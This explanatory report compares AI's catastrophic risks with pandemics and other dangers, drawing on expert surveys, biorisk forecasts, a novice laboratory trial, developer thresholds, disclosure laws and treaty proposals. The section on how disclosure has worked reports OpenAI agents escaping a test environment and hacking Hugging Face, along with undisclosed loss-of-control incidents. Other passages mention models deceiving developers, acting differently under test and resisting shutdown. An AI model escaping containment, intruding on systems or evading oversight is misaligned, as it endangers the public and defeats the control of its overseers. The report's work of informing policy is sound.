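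Some of the 3 points might also exist without AI. Suppose attackers would have caused 0.4 points of the pathogen risk without AI's help, so AI adds 2.6. Suppose also that AI-designed vaccines have cut the risk from other pandemics from 1.5 points to 1. The net effect of AI is then an increase of 2.1 points, from 1.9 without it to 4 with it. The risk from AI could therefore be correctly given as 3, 2.6 or 2.1 points, depending on which of these effects are counted.

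### What 272 experts were estimating

This ambiguity affects the largest recent survey of how AI's dangers compare with one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

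For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something such as democracy or privacy. They did this once assuming that the world carries on as usual, and once assuming that governments and companies take "pragmatic", cost-effective precautions.

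| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

In the business-as-usual world, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against calculating a combined risk from these figures, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they did not ask about the combined risk. Treating the 18 as independent would give a chance of 85% or more of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The categories also overlap. They accept that an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the top two rows may partly cover the same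 disaster.

The percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the 2022 tournament, whose AI specialists gave a far lower 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, so financial losses alone did not count. The experts in the MIT study may also have been unusually worried, since some had nominated themselves and all rated only their own subjects.

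It is less clear whether they estimated the harm that AI adds or all the harm in which AI plays a part. One expert asked in a written comment whether harm meant an absolute amount or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". The expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, so that some of them die waiting for a transplant. We could count all of those deaths, or we could subtract the ones that would have happened without the formula, since the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients might never have received.

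Other comments suggest that the experts counted harm differently. One counted all harm involving AI, writing that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than $20 billion a year, so the total would reach the $100 billion threshold within five years even without growth. But criminals would have carried out some of those attacks without AI. Another expert counted only the harm that AI adds, and thought this was limited for misinformation because people already believe falsehoods from television news.

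A third expert pointed out that the scale also ignores benefits. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each were out of work for a year, together they would lose $100 billion. That would be a "catastrophe" on the financial scale, even if AI had made most people better off.

The estimate for environmental harm is especially hard to interpret. Experts gave it a 12% chance of being catastrophic even with precautions, and only 34 of the 272 claimed expertise in it. If they meant the devastation of a whole continent by 2030, they must have included climate damage from other sources, because data centres alone could hardly cause that much harm. The estimate is easier to defend if they meant financial damage. At $100 per tonne, a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would cause $100 billion of damage, although most of it would happen after 2030. One expert described the environment as a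 risk that was "already severe without AI".

The study's two scenarios both include AI, so the difference between them only estimates what precautions would achieve. To estimate what AI adds, Saeri and colleagues would need a third scenario in which AI was absent or had stopped improving.

For some risks, the third scenario would change nothing. No AI system could pursue its own goals in a world without AI, so AI adds all of the 17% for that risk. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks probably includes attacks that people would have carried out without AI. If those made up more than about a fifth of the 21%, AI pursuing its own goals would be the larger added risk, even though it ranks lower in the table.

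## How much AI adds to the risk of a pandemic

Researchers have come closer to measuring how much AI adds to the risk of a pandemic than to the risk of any other catastrophe. They have surveyed forecasters about how the risk would change as AI improved and tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The forecasts were alarming, but the laboratory result was fairly reassuring.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

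For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it under 13 scenarios for what AI might be able to do by early 2026.

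The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. Several other advances had a similar effect, and the generalists gave similar answers.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. With two kinds of safeguard, that estimate fell to 0.4%. AI developers would keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and stop users from tricking the models into giving dangerous answers, and major economies would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. The 0.4% appears soon after the 1.5% in the study's abstract, but the two figures come from different scenarios.

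| Scenario | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The experts forecast only 2028, so we calculated the ten-year column ourselves, assuming that the risk is the same every year and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. These assumptions are unrealistic, because AI and the defences against it will both change, and an attack would probably lead governments to tighten controls.

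AI had met the condition for the 1.5% forecast by the time the study came out. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists in April 2025, although the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. This does not necessarily mean that the yearly risk is now 1.5%.

A later survey by the institute suggests otherwise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the risk estimates that 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists made some months after o3 passed the test. The median was again 0.3%, even though this survey's definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys questioned different groups, and some of the 77 may not have known about o3's result. But if forecasters believed that passing the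 test multiplied the risk by five, the second median should have been much higher. Perhaps the first group assumed that an AI able to pass so early would also be very useful in a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 beginners

A high test score does not show that a model is useful in a laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, but that it was unclear how much this would help beginners with practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

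The participants, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and its members generally got further before getting stuck. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have helped participants a little, but the trial cannot rule out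 that it made no difference or hindered them.

Part of the difficulty was that the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not know enough to notice the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the group with AI became less convinced that it had helped.

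### What the trial leaves open

The trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but few people in either group succeeded. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The study also tested old models. Models from late 2026 are much more capable, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

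The trial did not include skilled users either. An experienced biologist is better at asking the right question and recognising a wrong answer, and Hong and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers. There are far fewer trained biologists than beginners, but each needs much less help to become dangerous. No laboratory trial of comparable size seems to have tested experienced biologists.

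Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. However, an attacker could spend more than eight weeks, study at home or work with other people, which the participants could not do.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on the idea that hands-on skill is a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical work to build a bomb. The trial partly supports their argument, since five beginners completed the core tasks without a teacher or AI. But if some people can learn the work from the internet, AI is less likely to determine whether they succeed.

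Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that assessing whether AI increases biological risk requires a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. By this standard, the trial is a good test of one step, the laboratory work. Someone who can do that work must still want to cause an epidemic, obtain what they need, avoid being caught and release something that spreads. The trial does not measure how much AI would help with the rest.

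### How forecasters reacted

Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters before the trial's results were known. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters came closest with 8% and 16%.

In the first study, most forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test. In the second, they overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Anyone who judges the danger by test scores is likely to repeat the second mistake.

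After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which would lower the ten-year risk from about 3% to 2%. Thirty left their forecast unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. A small change seems reasonable, because a weak trial of old models is only modest evidence about the risk in 2028.

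Parry and colleagues also asked what more worrying results would mean. If 25% of the AI group succeeded in a future trial and only 5% of the internet group did, the median forecast would be 0.7%. Success in the laboratory would be five times as likely with AI, but the risk of an outbreak would only roughly double. One likely reason is that "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, most of which don't involve AI-assisted beginners. If half of the participants succeeded, the median would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that experts gave for a similar scenario in the 2025 study.

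The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter of them put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. By comparison, the highest median forecast for AI's effect is a fivefold increase in risk. A person's estimate of the total risk therefore depends more on how dangerous they think biology is in general than on what they think about AI.

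### Developers' thresholds

AI companies mostly judge biological risk by testing whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards, without estimating how likely an epidemic is. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), companies have converged on a threshold based on how much a model helps non-experts. The Forum, an industry body that also helped to fund the laboratory trial, says a threshold based on likelihood and severity would measure risk directly but be difficult to apply reliably. Google DeepMind does estimate harm to decide which scenarios deserve most attention, but its Gemini 3 Pro report calls the estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little data.

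Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 above the first threshold and below the second, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same classification, again with some uncertainty.

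The CB-1 classification and the laboratory trial, in which beginners gained no significant advantage, can both be right. The newer models are about a year ahead of those in the trial, and a developer has good reason to add safeguards before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. But the classification cannot simply replace the trial's result, because a developer can reach it without watching beginners do the work in a laboratory.

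In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence from the company's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. In each of two research exercises, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without it, up from 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

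The low feasibility scores are probably stronger evidence than the participants' opinions, since people in the laboratory trial also overestimated how much AI would help. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, but he wants Anthropic to specify what score would have crossed it, and he doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. If nobody sets that score beforehand, a company could judge each new model to be only slightly more dangerous than the last and never decide that one has crossed the threshold.

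The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. The June and November judgements may therefore be based on different standards, so we cannot treat them as measurements on the same scale.

A model's risk also depends on its safeguards. Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5, the version of its model for the general public, with almost all biology questions blocked, because dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut these blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to avoid stopping harmless work, but still barred areas such as virology and toxicology. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos version,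 according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Such measures cover only part of what the experts assumed when they gave their 0.4% forecast. They assumed that all the most advanced models would have private weights and that major economies would require checks on orders of genetic material. No single company can bring about either condition. Anyone can already download the weights of many capable models, and users can remove those models' safeguards.

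### AI against disease

Blocking biology questions also withholds knowledge that people use to fight disease. There is evidence that AI can help them, but most of it measures performance on a task rather than how many infections or deaths AI prevents.

Some of this work is on surveillance and forecasting. *EpidemIQs* (2025) presents a team of AI agents that carries out an epidemic modelling study from the initial question to the written paper. The team completed every study at a cost of $1.57 and received an average score of 7.98 from human evaluators, compared with 5.06 and 5.68 for single agents. So far it handles only one type of model and has not been tested on forecasting a current outbreak with real data. *EpiLLM* (2025) adapts language models to forecast how a disease spreads between places over time. Better forecasts would give governments more time to prepare, but they would save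 lives only if governments acted on them.

AI is already useful in diagnosis. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis. This is especially valuable where there are few radiologists. A new disease would be harder to diagnose this way, because at first the software would have few or no images of it to learn from.

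Vaccines may take longer to test and manufacture than to design. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, then needed most of the year to test and produce it. AI that designs vaccines faster would therefore save little time against a similar virus. It could help much more if it also sped up testing and manufacturing, or against diseases for which nobody knows how to make a good vaccine.

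An invented example shows how large AI's benefits would need to be. Suppose that without AI, 60 of every 100 expected epidemic deaths come from natural outbreaks and 40 from human-caused ones. If AI makes human-caused epidemics five times as likely, as in the forecast of 1.5%, the total rises from 100 to 260, and AI would have to prevent about 62% of all epidemic deaths to cancel the harm. If safeguards keep human-caused epidemics to only a third more likely, as in the forecast of 0.4%, the total rises to about 113, and AI would have to prevent about 12%. AI's benefits could plausibly outweigh the harm in the second case, but would need to be extraordinary to do so in the first.

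### Whether AI ranks above pandemics

Natural outbreaks are still a larger danger than human-caused ones for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 each killed more than that, as did Covid-19. Five such events in about 109 years suggest a natural risk of nearly 5% a year, or nearly 4% if Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Even the highest median forecast for human-caused epidemics, 1.5%, is less than half of either figure, and it includes accidents and attacks that don't involve AI.

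The order may reverse for much larger disasters. In the 2022 tournament, biological specialists thought engineered pathogens were more than three times as likely as natural ones to kill a tenth of humanity. That death toll is about 8,000 times the threshold in the 2025 study, so neither the newer forecasts nor the trial can show how much AI adds to the risk of a disaster on that scale.

The ranking also depends on whether we count AI-assisted epidemics under pandemics or under AI. If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, AI accounts for at least 1.2 percentage points, or four fifths of the total. A ranking by cause would then move most of that risk from pandemics to AI. If the risk rises only to 0.4%, AI accounts for about a quarter of it, and most of the risk stays under pandemics. AI's true share is probably somewhat higher in both cases, because the experts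 who forecast 0.3% for 2028 already expected some AI progress by then.

The trial is a reason to rank AI slightly lower for anyone who puts it first mainly because they fear it will help amateurs make pathogens. That fear was the example given at the launch of the Lancet Commission's report. The trial has little bearing on rankings like Ord's, where AI comes first mainly because people might lose control of it. A repeat of the trial with current models and some trained biologists would be much more informative. Forecasters expected that about 7% of AI-assisted beginners would succeed in a 2026 repeat, so a result near 25% would be a strong reason to rank AI higher.

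## Proposals for disclosure and international agreement

Outside researchers can test whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory, but they know much less about how AI systems behave inside the companies that build them. Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, notes that private companies control most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails. People who rank AI among the worst dangers often want laws requiring companies to share this data. Many also want governments to agree on limits for AI, as they have for nuclear weapons.

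### From a ranking to a policy

Supporters of these proposals usually argue by analogy. They say that AI could cause a disaster as bad as a nuclear war or a pandemic, so governments should manage it as they manage those dangers, through monitoring, compulsory reporting and treaties.

The comparison of dangers is fairly secure because the argument doesn't depend on AI ranking first. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction, but even they gave it the largest share of any extra money. Leaders in the UN's surveys thought institutions were poorly prepared for AI.

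The claim about existing safeguards is only partly true. Inspectors check civil nuclear plants in most countries, but the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining. A call for an AI treaty could therefore mean anything from regular inspections to a promise that nobody checks.

The conclusion also assumes that methods which work for other dangers would work for AI, which differs from them in several ways.

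- **Private developers.** Governments built the nuclear arsenals, but companies build the most capable AI. A treaty binds states, so each state would also need a law that binds its companies. This is an obstacle but not a new one, since inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already visit private chemical plants.
- **Fast change.** It took 25 years to get from the first atomic bomb to a treaty in force against the spread of nuclear weapons. AI companies replace their best models within months, so a rule that names a particular capability or amount of computing may soon be out of date.
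- **Dual use.** The same AI model can find a security flaw for the engineer who will fix it or for a thief. Uranium has peaceful uses too, but far fewer people need it.
- **Hard verification.** Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and they treat 25 kilograms of the highly enriched kind as roughly enough for a bomb. Anyone who has an AI model can copy it like any other file. Training a leading model takes large data centres, which satellites can see, but nobody can tell from outside what the chips are computing.

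Verification is probably the most serious problem for a treaty. It matters less for disclosure laws, because a state can pass them without other countries' consent and demand documents from companies on its own territory. Disclosure would also help with the rankings' main weakness, that estimates for AI rest mostly on judgement. If companies had to report every loss of control, forecasters would at least know how often the early steps towards a disaster occur.

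### What the disclosure rules require

California was the first American state to pass such a law for the most advanced models. The law, SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

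These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft. If the company makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

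Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control. These thresholds for harm are far below the 2022 tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, but the single-incident requirement would exclude three separate attacks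 that each did $500 million of damage, as well as the slow erosion of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it the following March. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the act with California's law and give New York's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules. One marked difference from California's law, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, is that developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

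The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code gives no number of deaths for these risks. Companies must send their frameworks and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries where this would help reduce the risk. In many cases they must also let independent evaluators test the model, which neither American law requires. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

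| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle safety risks | No special protection | Signatories promise not to retaliate |
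| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The figures for New York's fines come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The EU could fine a company with revenue of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation.

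### How disclosure has worked so far

California's AI safety law, SB 53, had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The law did not apply, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

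The definition of a critical safety incident largely explains this. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now calls the narrower version a mistake.

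Wiener has a good case, because near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis are often the best evidence about rare disasters. A reporting system that covers only incidents that cause injuries will leave out most AI near misses.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack in November, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the allegation is true, estimates of how often this happens that relied on public reports would have been too low by a factor of about three.

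An OpenAI spokesperson said that California's lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Even under a broader version of SB 53, the public would not have learned about all 80 incidents. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027. Until then, there is no official count for checking whether companies are reporting what they should.

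There is better evidence that companies publish frameworks, but most of the largest did so before they had to. California's legislature noted this in SB 53 and complained that the reporting was uneven. The law's main change is that a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own rules. This gives companies a reason to keep their rules vague, because breaches of precise rules are easier to catch. Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic did not specify which score would cross its threshold for biological weapons also applies to SB 53, which leaves companies to define their own thresholds.

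Weak enforcement makes this worse. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a trivial sum for the biggest companies. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also lowered the fines in the original proposal and dropped its requirement for outside audits. A regulator that relies on a company's own documents will struggle to spot what the company has left out.

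Employees could fill that gap, but their protection is limited. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people who qualify. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they exclude an engineer on another team who notices a danger. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law.

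Companies mainly object to losing secrecy. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued California over a different law, which makes companies describe their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The more cautious SB 53 lets companies black out trade secrets and security details if they explain why. Some secrecy also protects the public, since a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could help an attacker. A confidential report to a competent regulator would avoid that problem, but people outside the government would have to trust the regulator to read it.

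Cost is a weaker objection to these laws than to most regulation, because small companies are exempt from the expensive parts. Costs could rise if every state wrote its own version. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with such a law. A company can meet several reporting deadlines by following the shortest one, but differing definitions would require separate legal work. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

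OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have changed its mind about the danger or preferred one clear law to a series of lawsuits.

### Scientific panels on AI and climate

Governments can make little use of company reports they cannot interpret. They rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the evidence on climate change. Supporters of international action on AI often want an equivalent, and two bodies now do part of that work.

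| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | 1988 | After the 2023 AI summit in Britain | 2025 |
| Who writes | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | More than 100 independent experts | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity |
| Role of governments | 195 member governments approve the summary line by line | Over 30 countries nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The UN General Assembly appoints the members |
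| Full assessments | Every five to seven years | Yearly | Yearly |

None of the three can make rules, and all avoid telling governments which policies to adopt. The IPCC differs mainly in how closely it involves governments, whose delegates go through the summary of each report sentence by sentence until they all accept it. This process is slow and may contribute to the caution that Kemp and colleagues blame for the neglect of extreme warming. But a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it later.

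Unlike the IPCC's assessments, the *International AI Safety Report* can be published every year and does not need any government's approval. The 2026 edition could therefore discuss loss of control without diplomats agreeing to each sentence, but governments are also free to ignore the report. A seven-year cycle like the IPCC's would be too slow for AI, because most of the systems in an assessment would be obsolete before it was published.

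The UN panel has more official standing than the *International AI Safety Report*, because the General Assembly created it and chose its members, over the objections of the United States. Its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so the panel cannot assess AI in nuclear command or autonomous weapons, even though AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war is one of the main reasons to compare the two dangers. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, the panel warned in its first report, presented in July 2026, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growth.

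The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, helped to bring about the UN climate convention two years later. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. Governments had a shared account of the problem for more than three decades and still disagreed about who should pay to solve it. AI experts have not reached that level of agreement about the danger of AI. If a similar panel on AI had to approve a single estimate of the risk of extinction, it would probably produce either a very wide range or no number.

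### Red lines, the UN dialogue and the Manchester Compact

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to enforce those bans. They left the choice to governments but suggested examples, including bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission or that people cannot shut down.

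Some of these lines would be much easier to enforce than others, and the ones that matter most to someone worried about extinction are among the hardest to check. Anyone can examine a product to see whether it breaks a ban on AI that impersonates people. A rule against systems that people can't shut down is harder to enforce because it depends on how a system would behave in a situation that may not have arisen yet. Developers would have to test for that behavior, and a system might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested.

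Governments have not met the request, though they have held many meetings, including AI summits in Britain, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi (Oweke, *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*). The broadest is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*).

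The dialogue's mandate is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. CADE's list of recurring themes includes closing the gap between rich and poor countries, building infrastructure, and protecting human rights and children, but not catastrophic risk. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says that advanced chips and computing power are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. For many other countries, missing out on AI is a more immediate worry than catastrophic risk. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that new UN bodies for AI could prove hollow.

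Britain's proposal is more focused. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will try to get agreed in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

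- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The guardrail on disclosure would extend rules similar to SB 53 to other countries, and the guardrail on independent checks goes further than either American law. The guardrail on human oversight is the most ambitious, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee oversight of a system more capable than its supervisors. The guardrail on beneficial use is so broad that almost any government could agree to it without changing anything. It also covers public confidence, which may depend more on proposals that would give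 people a say in the rules, such as citizens' assemblies.

The announcement included no thresholds, inspections or penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain has no equivalent of SB 53, so it will be asking other countries to accept duties it has not yet imposed at home.

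The G20 is also a difficult place to start. Stan reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) that the United States, which holds the 2026 presidency, asked members not to create new institutions for governing AI. In September, G20 ministers called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, though their statement also allows for international discussion.

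The group works by consensus and cannot compel anyone. Stan adds that its wording still matters because national governments cite it when they act domestically.

### What nuclear and pandemic agreements have achieved

Supporters of an AI treaty often point to nuclear inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check. Each country declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers, install cameras and look for missing or undeclared material.

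The inspection system has probably done a good deal to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from building them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also failed in important ways. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty did not eliminate existing arsenals, which account for most of the nuclear danger, and the last agreement limiting those of the United States and Russia expired in February 2026.

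The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrains countries that don't yet have nuclear weapons, but the greatest danger from AI comes from the companies and countries in the lead. Arms-control treaties between the leading powers are therefore a closer model for an AI agreement, though they are harder to negotiate.

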